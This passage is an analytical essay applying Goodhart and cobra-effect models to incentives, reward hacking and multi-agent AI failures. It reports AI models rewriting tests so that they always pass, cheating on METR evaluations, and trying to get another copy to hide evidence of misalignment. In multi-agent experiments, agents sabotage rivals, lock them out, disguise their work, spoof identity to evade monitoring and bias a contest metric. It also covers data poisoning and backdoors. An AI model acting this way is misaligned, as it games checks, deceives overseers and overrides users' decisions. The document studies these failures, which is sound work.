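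Suppose a unit of cheating or copying adds 3 points to its own score, and a unit of studying adds 2 points to each. Cheating is then the faster way to raise the test score, and copying is the faster way to raise the homework score. The teacher can nevertheless make the student study. If the test has weight b and the homework 1 − b, and scores rise in proportion to effort, each unit of effort adds

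- 3b to the grade if the student cheats on the test,
- 3(1 − b) if the student copies the homework,
- 2b + 2(1 − b) = 2 if the student studies.

Studying is the best strategy for students as long as b is between one third and two thirds. If the teacher counts only the test, students will cheat.

If studying adds just 1 point to each score, no weights on the scores will induce the student to study. The student can replace a unit of studying with a third of a unit of cheating and a third of a unit of copying, get the same two scores, and have a third of a unit left over. The teacher can induce studying only if the amounts of cheating and copying needed to replace one unit of studying add up to at least one unit. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this condition to any number of actions and scores. Their condition depends on the smallest amount of effort, spread over any actions, that matches everything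 one unit of the desired action achieves. If this is less than one unit, no rule that rewards higher scores will produce the desired action. If it is exactly one unit, a simple weighted sum of the scores will, so a more complicated formula has no advantage.

An earlier result of this kind, as summarized in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), is that a regulator can reward improvement only if some form of it is more cost-efficient than all gaming. In the classroom, efficiency must be measured over both scores together, because studying raises either score alone more slowly than gaming does.

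To apply this, the regulator has to know which actions it wants and how much each action adds to each score. Kleinberg and Raghavan explicitly assume the second and suggest relaxing that assumption in future work. Deciding which actions to want is less simple than it looks. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, from working more effectively to outright cheating. Advocates of high-stakes tests want to see only the first three, but a school might reasonably defend any of the next three, which are reallocation, alignment and coaching.

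Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use causation to distinguish improvement from gaming. People improve when they respond to a rule in a way that raises the quality the regulator cares about, and they game the rule when their response changes its decision but not that quality. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get the job become better engineers. If good engineers just happen to contribute more, the company learns nothing from the extra contributions and the applicants gain no skill. The data on past applicants could look the same in both cases.

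For a rule f, they measure improvement as

I(f) = (average quality after people respond to f) − (average quality before).

The rule encourages improvement if this average is positive and gaming otherwise. One person who improves a lot can therefore outweigh nine who cheat.

Miller and colleagues then prove that finding a rule with I(f) > 0 involves solving a causal problem. Suppose a procedure finds such a rule whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. It can be applied to two variables known to be causally linked, where the first is the quality to improve and people can change only the second. If the procedure finds a rule, the second variable causes the first; otherwise, the first causes the second. Running the procedure once per link therefore gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, which cannot in general be determined from observational data alone.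 The proof assumes that people can always improve an effect by changing one of its causes. They stress that good incentives are still possible, since a regulator can learn causal structure by experiment.

A regulator need not reward only the features that cause the quality, as one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose study causes knowledge, knowledge causes the test score, and the reward depends only on the score, which does not cause knowledge. People can change how much they study or raise the score directly, and the cost of doing both contains a term C₁₂ that is negative if one makes the other easier. Average knowledge changes by −C₁₂, so under the same test and reward it rises by 0.5 when C₁₂ = −0.5 and falls by 0.5 when C₁₂ = +0.5. The regulator therefore has to know people's costs as well as the causal graph.

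Later papers try to rely on less prior knowledge of causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes some work in which the regulator experiments indirectly as it revises its rule, and other work that uses the published rules themselves to infer causes. Both kinds of work are limited to predicting numbers rather than categories. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), a decision-maker that does not know which features affect the outcome can find out by publishing a rule and observing how people change the features it rewards. In Hanoi this would have meant counting the rats left in the sewers as well as the tails. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that using causal graphs or lists of improvable features to separate improvement from manipulation requires domain knowledge that is often unavailable.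 Its model needs no such list, and the region in which people manipulate can depend on the rule in force.

This research mostly covers the normal cobra effect. Miller and colleagues model every response as an intervention on a person's own features. A school that enters only its strong pupils for a test does not change any pupil's features, so their definition of gaming does not cover this case.

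*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of a rule's manipulability, defined as the largest gain in the metric that one participant can get per unit of welfare lost. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data, and the coordinator sees only what they report. The index covers both selection and intervention, but it requires an estimate of welfare separate from the metric. It also works poorly where cheating doesn't reduce welfare, as in the table above, because the denominator is then zero.

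### Designers, users and reward hacking

Coding is a convenient setting for studying reward hacking, because a program can pass its tests without doing what the designer asked for.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that learns to rewrite the function that tests its code, replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. This is a clear case of a normal cobra effect, since the model changes the tests instead of doing the work. The experimenters gave the model write access to the tests so that they could study this behaviour, and they do not claim that developers usually do this. They also note that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than altering its internal representations.

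A more revealing design uses two graders. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 programming problems and holds back another 163. The reward comes from a leaky grader, plus a small component for formatting. A strict grader checks the same submissions but never affects the reward. If, say, 90% of submissions pass the leaky grader and 40% pass the strict one, at least half have earned the reward without meeting the stricter standard. In some runs the instructions describe the testing mechanism, and in others the models learn about it beforehand from synthetic documents. The strict grader is also a metric, and it would come under the same pressure if the designers rewarded it.

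*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that "character training", which is meant to instil rules or values in a model, did not prevent reward hacking. The experiments used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some versions went through character training before reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could cheat on. The test problems included some whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass them only by hacking or by special-casing the tests.

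In the cobra equation, character training is an attempt to put honesty into G_A0, the agent's original goal, so that cheating conflicts with that goal. The result is compatible with a reward that outweighs this conflict. But the equation assumes that the original goal stays unchanged when the regulator adds the metric to it. This is reasonable for a teacher who is offered a bonus. Reinforcement learning, however, adjusts the same parameters that hold whatever the model valued before, so it may weaken G_A0 instead of outweighing it.

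When a developer trains a model on users' approval, the users act as regulators. They want good answers but click "thumbs up" on pleasing ones, so a model can raise its approval by being more useful or by being more flattering. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, a designer with a single score can induce useful work only if it raises approval at least as much per unit of effort as flattery does. It probably doesn't on questions where users cannot judge the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company partly blamed an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

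A second score can help for the same reason that homework helps the teacher. Suppose developers reward a coding assistant both for approval and for passing tests. As in the classroom example, flattery adds 3 to approval, rigging the tests adds 3 to the test score, and honest work adds 2 to each. Honest work then earns the most reward if approval has between one third and two thirds of the total weight. If approval had a weight of 0.8, the developers would be training the assistant to flatter, and at 0.2 they would be training it to rig the tests. In practice they do not know these rates, which probably vary from task to task and change as the model learns.

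### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up.

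METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
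| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Scoring the cheating attempts as failures treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated, although it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. Scoring them as successes treats it as able to do all of those tasks. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval in that row runs to 11,400 hours, or more than a year.

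METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

METR did not reward the model for a long time horizon, so with respect to METR, the cheating was unrewarded exploitation of a known kind of test. If the model learned to cheat because OpenAI's training rewarded passing tests, the cheating is a cobra effect that began with a different regulator, OpenAI. This origin is plausible, but the evaluation does not establish it. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats.

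A designer can penalise only the cheating it detects. The agent's reward then becomes the metric minus a penalty for getting caught, and the agent can raise it by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so overt, and wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training might teach a model to conceal its intentions.

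### Whether the trained model is an adversary

The cobra equation starts with an agent that has a goal and then receives an incentive. A model in training does not obviously fit this description. Early on, it may rewrite a test by accident. If this raises its score, the training algorithm reinforces the behavior, and after many rounds the model rewrites tests routinely. The designer is using the algorithm to search possible models for one with a high score. On this view, the designer is the regulator, there is no second agent, and the failure is an ordinary single-agent one in which the designer's search has found a region where the metric no longer tracks the goal.

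This seems right for the early part of training. It also explains why we don't need to assume that the model dislikes its designers or understands what they want. The students in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model likewise have nothing against the teacher and only do what raises their grade.

It is less convincing for what METR saw. GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer in training, and it got round checks in METR's environment in ways that fitted the particular task. METR also observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment, and the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. A fixed habit such as printing "passed" would stop working as soon as someone changed the test. A system that reads the new test and finds a new way round it, without further training, plays the same role as the agent in the cobra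 model. One can check for this by changing the grader after training and seeing whether the cheating stops or changes form.

"Adversary" may still be too strong a word, because it suggests that the model has a goal opposed to its designers' that it would pursue even without the reward. Neither cobra effect requires such a goal. A model that has learned to seek high scores wherever there is a grader would behave as METR describes even if it had no other goal.

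## Accidental steering and coordination failure

Accidental steering and coordination failure, two of the failures in Manheim's list, can happen without a cheat or a regulator. In accidental steering, agents together push a system too far without meaning to, and in coordination failure, agents with compatible goals clash. Manheim gives two toy models of each.

### Pushing one metric too far

Manheim calls Model 1.1 "group overoptimization". Agent i can raise the metric by an amount α_i. Each α_i is smaller than a limit a, so no agent can cross the limit alone, but the agents can cross it together. The model reads

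M_i = G_i, where M_i ≤ a

M_i = M_i(a) − G_i, where M_i > a

M_i(a) is the value of the metric at the limit.

These equations define the metric by a condition on the metric itself, so one must already know M_i to choose the line that calculates it. Suppose a and M_i(a) are both 10. If the goal is 12, the first line gives 12, which is too high for its condition, and the second gives −2, which is too low for its condition, so no value of the metric satisfies the equations. If the goal is −3, the first line gives −3 and the second gives 13, and both values satisfy their conditions.

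The model works if we read it in reverse, with the goal depending on the metric. The goal then equals M_i up to the limit and M_i(a) − M_i beyond it. This also fits Manheim's verbal description, in which optimising beyond the limit harms the agent's goal.

Suppose three agents can each add 4 to the metric. After two have acted, the metric and the goal are both at 8. The third agent expects to bring the goal to 12, but the metric passes 10 and the goal drops to −2. All three agents did the same thing, so the result would be the same in any order. Anyone who watches only the metric sees it rise to 12 and concludes that all is well. This is ordinary extremal Goodhart, except that none of these agents could have caused it alone.

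### A limit on the total

In Model 1.2, "catastrophic threshold failure", each agent's metric is simply its own variable, x_i, while the goal depends on the sum of all the variables:

M_i = x_i

G_i = a + Σx, where Σx ≤ T

G_i = a − Σx, where Σx > T

The letter a now stands for a starting value, and T is the limit. All the agents have the same goal, but each can see only its own contribution. With three agents and a limit of 10, the goal changes like this:

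| Contributions | Total | Shared goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | a + 9 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 10 | a + 10 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 11 | a − 11 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | a − 12 |

If every agent goes from 3 units to 4, every agent's metric improves, but their shared goal falls by 21. The first extra unit raises the goal by 1, while the second, though identical, lowers it by 21.

Knowing the limit doesn't help the agents unless they also know how many of them there are. An agent that knows the limit is 10 and believes it has one partner will contribute 5. If three agents all reason this way, the total is 15 and the goal falls to a − 15. A designer who tests the agents singly or in pairs may not find the problem, because one agent contributing 4 units brings the goal to a + 4, and two bring it to a + 8.

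Manheim expects uncoordinated agents to manipulate different factors in the system, because it is usually easier and more rewarding to choose one that nobody else is manipulating yet. This makes the failure harder to foresee, because each agent may know a good deal about its own factor, but nobody has seen the system with all the factors at high levels at once.

The definition of accidental steering changed slightly between his texts. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, one agent changes the system in a way that another agent, the victim, did not anticipate. In the 2019 paper, several agents change the system and at least one of them did not anticipate the result, so a case can count even if some of them foresaw it. If an agent who foresaw the result also wanted it, that agent would be an adversary and the steering would no longer be accidental.

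### The book about flies

Manheim's example of a runaway system is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies at first-day prices of $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 (Nanopolitan, *Internet Meme of the Day*, 2011).

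Eisen watched the page and worked out the pattern. About once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

which is growth of nearly 27% a round, enough to double the price in about three days. Ten rounds multiply a price by about 10.78. That takes bordeebook's copy from its first-day price to $23,698,655.93, the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the problem. If the spiral had begun at about that level, it would have needed some 51 rounds to reach the peak, or a little over seven weeks without anybody looking.

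Neither rule causes runaway prices by itself. Against a rival who asks a fixed $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets one of $127.06, and both prices stay there. When the rules respond to each other, prices keep rising only if the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. Given profnath's rule, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have caused this.

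Eisen thought that profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. He guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and charged more to cover the cost of buying a copy elsewhere if somebody ordered one. If he was right, each seller used the other's price as a proxy for the book's market value. The proxy stopped indicating that value once the other price also came from a program that was doing the same. Profnath's rule still worked as intended, keeping it the cheaper of the two every day, but at a price nobody would pay.

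This is accidental steering by Manheim's definition, because the two programs drove the prices out of the range where the proxy worked and apparently neither seller foresaw it. It fits the threshold model only loosely, since the book did not become unsellable at any one price, and the only harm was a few weeks without a buyer. Eisen also noticed that anyone who could predict the sellers' prices to five digits might take advantage of them, which would turn the accident into adversarial misalignment.

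### More papers and worse methods

Manheim also cites a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath of how research methods decline. In the model, laboratories compete by publishing, and those that publish more pass on their methods to more new laboratories. Methods that produce many papers therefore spread whether or not the papers are right. Manheim summarises this as academics finding "novel ways to degrade statistical rigor". That wording makes the decline sound deliberate, but it can happen even if every scientist is honest and simply does what successful colleagues do.

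The following numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true. A careful laboratory tests 20 hypotheses a year, detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. A hasty laboratory tests 40, detects 40% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 15% of the false ones.

| Laboratory | True findings a year | False findings a year | Papers a year |
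| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Hasty | 1.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

Both laboratories produce the same number of true findings, but the hasty one publishes nearly three times as many papers. If each produces new laboratories in proportion to its papers, and 10% are hasty at the start, about 87% are hasty after four generations. The share of published findings that are false rises from 46% to 75%.

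Each laboratory raises its own metric, the number of papers, and together they damage the reliable literature they all depend on. This resembles Model 1.2, except that the decline is steady, with no threshold, and people may notice it but be unable to stop it. The decline could also be described as a cobra effect, because universities and funders act somewhat like a regulator when they choose whom to support by counting papers. Manheim mentions a more general model by Braganza, based partly on Smaldino and McElreath's, in which agents try both to beat each other on a metric and to serve a shared social goal. They can still develop new strategies that together subvert the goal.

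### Overfishing when everyone sees it coming

Overfishing is Manheim's other example of a threshold failure, but a doubtful one. His version, in which each group sees only its local fish, is accidental steering. But fishing fleets can also ruin a stock knowingly.

Three groups fishing the same stock can illustrate the tragedy of the commons. Suppose an extra tonne is worth 1 to the group that catches it and lowers every group's later catch by 0.5. The group gains 0.5 overall, so it catches the tonne. If all three do this, each gains 1 and loses 1.5, which leaves it 0.5 worse off than if they had all held back. Even with a perfect forecast, each group would still do better by catching the extra tonne, whatever the others do.

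The two cases call for different remedies. In the three-agent model with a limit of 10, publishing the running total would be enough to prevent the failure, because the agents share a goal and would stop at 10. It would not help the fishing groups in the last paragraph, who need a quota or some other way to bind one another. Manheim cites Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources to support the point that people can limit overuse only if they notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism. In the tragedy of the commons, they have noticed the conflict but lack the mechanism.

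A sharp, well-known limit is an intermediate case. Suppose the stock collapses if the total catch exceeds 10 tonnes, and a collapse would harm each group more than an extra tonne would benefit it. If the other two groups will take 6 tonnes between them, even a selfish third group has reason to stop at 4. If it expects them to go over the limit anyway, it has reason to catch what it can while there are still fish. The third group already knows the limit, so to hold back it needs confidence that the others will also hold back.

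Manheim seems to have been unsure where to put the example. He lists it under accidental steering but introduces it as a "type of coordination failure", and he adds that the groups are typically selfish, which makes the dynamics more extreme. Overfishing that everyone foresees fits better under coordination failure, at least if goals count as compatible when all the parties would prefer the same restraint.

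### Bidding for a shared resource

In Model 2.1, "unintended resource contention", agents first spend money to win shares of a fixed resource and then spend what is left to make use of their shares. If agent i bids c_i, it receives the share

R_i = c_i / Σc.

The goal adds up the benefits from everyone's use of the resource, so an agent also gains when others use their shares well.

If two agents with 10 units of money each both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 units left for using it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 units left. Manheim doesn't specify the benefit function, but if each agent's output is its remaining money multiplied by its share, their combined output falls from 9 to 5.

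An agent that cares only about its own output cannot escape by bidding less. If it cuts its bid from 5 to 1 while the other stays at 5, its share falls to a sixth and its output falls from 2.5 to 1.5. But the *combined* output rises from 5 to about 5.67. Agents that really share a goal, and know that they do, should therefore keep lowering their bids until they are paying almost nothing. (They can't both bid exactly zero, because the formula would then divide zero by zero. They would need some other way to split the resource.)

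In Model 2.2, "unnecessary resource contention", all agents have identical reward functions, and Manheim says they overspend because they lack coordination. The arithmetic above suggests that they must also be wrong about something.

### Why agents with the same goal still bid

One possible mistake is about the other agent's ability. Suppose both agents want the combined output to be as large as possible and are in fact equally good at using the resource, but each believes that the other would get only a fraction k of the normal output from the same money and share. Each then bids to keep the resource out of what it takes to be worse hands. If they adjust their bids until neither wants to change, each ends up bidding

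c = 10(1 − k) / (3 − k).

| What each agent believes about the other | Bid by each | Combined output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As good as itself (k = 1) | Almost 0 | Almost 10 |
| Half as good (k = 0.5) | 2 | 8 |
| Useless (k = 0) | 3.33 | 6.67 |

In the last row, each agent behaves as if it were selfish, although both want the same thing. Each spends a third of its money on the contest and still gets half the resource. This can happen even if the agents judge each other's competence correctly. An agent that doesn't know the other's goal, and suspects the other will use the resource for something worthless, makes the same calculation with k = 0. Manheim says coordination is especially hard when agents incompletely know or understand each other's goals, and this is one way coordination can fail.

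The mistaken belief also gives Model 2.1 the metric it otherwise lacks, which is each agent's own estimate of the combined output. Each agent maximises this estimate. With k = 0.5 and both agents bidding 2, the estimate is 6, while the true figure is 8. The agents therefore think the contest has left them even worse off than it has, but they still see no reason to bid less.

Manheim notes that agents have a real reason to influence how the resource is divided when they value different uses of it, as scientists in different fields do. He also describes agents with unequal abilities, where the less capable one unknowingly harms its own goal by winning a resource it cannot use well. It would do better to let the other agent have it.

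Manheim goes too far when he writes that coordination "can in general be considered impossible". He relies on a 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard, which says roughly that any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards people for voting insincerely. This is a concern for people with conflicting preferences, but agents with identical goals gain nothing by misreporting what they want. Their problem is to find out that their goals are identical. Manheim also makes a milder, more plausible point, taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a bad arrangement can be stable even if everyone would prefer another, because no one can leave it on their own.

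### Agents writing one program

Software projects with several AI agents come close to Model 2.2, because the agents have the same task. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini of the AI developer Anthropic had 16 copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model work on one codebase to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote about 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000.

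According to Anthropic, sharing the work was easy while there were many separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because that is a single huge task. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. The agents did not disagree about the goal and had no private interest in whose fix survived, so this is a clear case of coordination failure.

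Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. In the runs with 80 agents, the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 proposed code changes (pull requests) but closed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For these two models, the fraction of proposals that made it into the program also fell steeply as the groups grew.

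Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their proposals accepted, mainly by staying out of files that other agents had written. Because a high acceptance rate can come from avoiding other agents rather than working with them, Anthropic also measured how much the agents edited each other's code. Only Sonnet 5 did well on both measures. Avoiding shared files prevents clashes, which may be enough when the job divides neatly, but it would not have helped with the Linux kernel.

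Anthropic tried giving the agents set roles or appointing one of them chief executive, but neither made much difference, and the games were bad in every version. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that the chief executive had no power because it could not cancel work or control a budget. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not test an executive with those powers.

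### A flooded job queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

The requests work much like the bids in Model 2.1. If ten agents each ask once a second, each sends a tenth of the requests, and that share stays the same if they all ask 30 times a second. No agent wants to be the only one that asks less often, and there is no sign that any of them meant to harm the others. Their goals were compatible at least in the sense that a simple rota could have served them all.

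The model fits only loosely because its bids use up the bidder's own money, while a request uses almost none of an agent's resources and puts most of the load on the system. If the flood of requests also took up bandwidth that the jobs needed, then the agents pushed the system past a limit that none of them was watching, and the run is also an example of accidental steering. The two figures don't show whether this happened. A system that could only handle 117 jobs would have accepted 117 even without the flood, and most of the 2.4 million requests would then have been pointless but done little damage.

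It is also a single run, and Anthropic reports it mainly to illustrate how copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. Agents with different habits might have flooded the queue less. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and their inclination to cooperate. The commentary favors limits that the system enforces, such as quotas and waiting times, which also work on agents that never read the forum.

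### Three migrations of one codebase

Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions is the hardest of these cases to classify. Three copies of the same Claude model each had a virtual machine, and a fourth machine ran a program written in Python. Each copy had instructions to rewrite that program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

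All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and in some cases disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all the agents agreed on a resolution; and episodes that never settled.

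About 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on LessWrong, ranks Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 in truces. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

The truce figure describes how the episodes ended and is weak evidence of how the agents behaved before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, and the episode ended as a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

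Coordination failure requires potentially compatible goals, but Anthropic discusses this experiment under the heading "Incompatible goals". Taken literally, the instructions do conflict. One program cannot be moved entirely into three languages, so even perfect coordination would have left two of the three instructions unfulfilled. But the agents shared an interest in ending the fight, because none of them had a stable program in any language while they kept replacing each other's versions. The time they spent undoing each other's work corresponds to the bids in Model 2.1, and the time left for the migration to the money left for using the resource. The agents also mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, and this kind of mistake about other agents' goals makes such contests worse. The fight therefore fits coordination failure fairly well, although the disagreement over the language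 does not.

The sabotage is neither accidental steering nor coordination failure, since both of those occur without a hostile agent. An agent that locks out a rival intends the harm, and one that disguises its work gives the others false evidence. The clash began without hostility but led to hostile behaviour within hours.

Some truces were also bad for the users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to run a performance contest and keep the fastest version. In one of these, the Rust agent proposed a measure it expected to win by, and reminded itself not to look as if it had chosen the measure for that reason. The other two agents conceded and gave up their users' tasks. According to the commentary, the agents had settled a question that was for the users to decide, which is a failure between principals and their agents as well as among the agents. In many of the better truces, the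 agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment. But the researchers deliberately assigned conflicting tasks, and the agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. The commentary reasonably treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how such conflicts develop but not how often they occur. A designer could have prevented this conflict by choosing a language before starting the agents, or at least made it milder by not letting them remove each other's access.

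## False evidence, hidden evidence and altered goals

In Anthropic's migration experiment, one agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. This would be input spoofing, because it would give the rival false evidence. Other agents locked rivals out of the shared machine. That is closer to goal co-option, which Manheim defines as an opponent controlling a system that the victim runs on or relies on.

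These attacks are easiest to sort by what the opponent interferes with. An opponent can change the world the victim observes. This leaves the evidence true, so it belongs under adversarial misalignment. The opponent can also falsify the data the victim receives or hide data from it. Or it can get into the victim's system and change the reward, labels or outputs.

### Real trades and sham orders

Manheim uses two versions of momentum ignition to distinguish changing the world from falsifying the data. In this market trick, a trader starts a price movement to lure others into following it.

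Suppose a share costs $10 and many trading programs treat a rising price as a sign that somebody has good news. A manipulator buys enough shares to push the price to $10.20. The programs buy too, pushing it to $10.60, and the manipulator sells to them. The data are correct, since the purchases and the price rise were real. The programs' only error is inferring that somebody has good news. Manheim therefore lists this version under adversarial misalignment.

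In the other version, the manipulator posts large orders to buy and cancels them before anyone can fill them. Programs that track open orders count these as real demand. Manheim describes this as illegal and classifies it as input spoofing, because the evidence does not come from genuine transactions.

The boundary is slightly blurred, because an open order is a real offer until the trader cancels it, and a fast enough seller could accept it. But the order expresses a wish to buy that the trader doesn't have. The two versions also carry different risks. In the first, the manipulator has to own the shares for a while and loses money if nobody follows. The second is easier for an exchange to detect afterwards, because a trader who cancels nearly every large order leaves a suspicious record, whereas real purchases look like anyone else's.

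### Poisoning what a learner knows

In Model 4.1, "input spoofing", the victim receives public data about the state of the world at time t, written D(x_i | t), where each x_i is an event. It builds a model from the data and uses it to choose actions that bring a reward, f(x | t). The opponent can generate some of the events. Manheim's verbal definition restricts input spoofing to false evidence, but the notation also allows real events, such as a genuine purchase of shares.

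Under that definition, the false evidence also enters the victim's training data. Sham orders can fool a finished model once, but a victim that keeps learning may go on making mistakes after the opponent has left. Suppose a program has seen 100 occasions on which buy orders far outnumbered sell orders, and has learned to buy on such occasions because the price rose after 70 of them. An opponent then stages 50 more with sham orders, and the price rises after none of them because there are no real buyers. The program's estimate falls from 70% to 47%, so it stops buying, although the signal is still right 70% of the time when the orders are genuine. If the opponent then gives up, the program needs another 200 genuine occasions to bring its estimate back to 60%.

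Manheim cites work by Wang and Chaudhuri on poisoning systems that learn continuously, and by Chen and colleagues on backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker planted in the training data. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the test cases don't contain the trigger.

Model 4.2, "active input spoofing", concerns a victim that chooses which data to collect. Such a learner saves effort by collecting only the most informative cases, so an opponent who can guess which cases those are gets far more influence from the same number of fakes. Suppose a spam filter receives 1,000 messages a day, and a person labels the 20 it classifies least confidently. An opponent sends 20 more messages designed to be hard to classify. They make up about 2% of the messages but could fill all 20 places in the day's training data.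 If the filter picked messages at random, it would pick fewer than one of them on average. Even if the person labels every message correctly, the filter will still learn from an unrepresentative sample.

Manheim's examples of this are honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract the victim's attention, and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. He also mentions two readers of Eisen's post about the book on flies, who suggested that a buyer could post a fake low offer to get a discount from a program that bases its price on other sellers' prices. If the program always asks 0.9983 times the lowest rival price, a fake $10 offer would lower its own price to $9.98. This last example fits Model 4.1 better, since a program that copies prices is not choosing what to learn from.

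### A scout that lies

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models notice when a source is lying. In each episode, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

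Suppose one road takes 20 minutes and another takes 25. Two honest scouts report 20 for the first road and the liar reports 50. A listener that averages the reports gets 30 and takes the slower road. One of Anthropic's two baselines works like this and trusts everybody. The other drops the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. (A single contradiction would show only that one of the two scouts was wrong.)

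As the liar lied more often, routing accuracy stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5 but fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models. Newer models generally came closer to the better baseline. Anthropic concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this unless prompted.

The liar in this test is fairly easy to catch, because it works alone and does not change its behaviour. A scout that told the truth until an important decision came up would be harder to catch, as would several scouts telling the same lie.

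### Steering agents towards billboards

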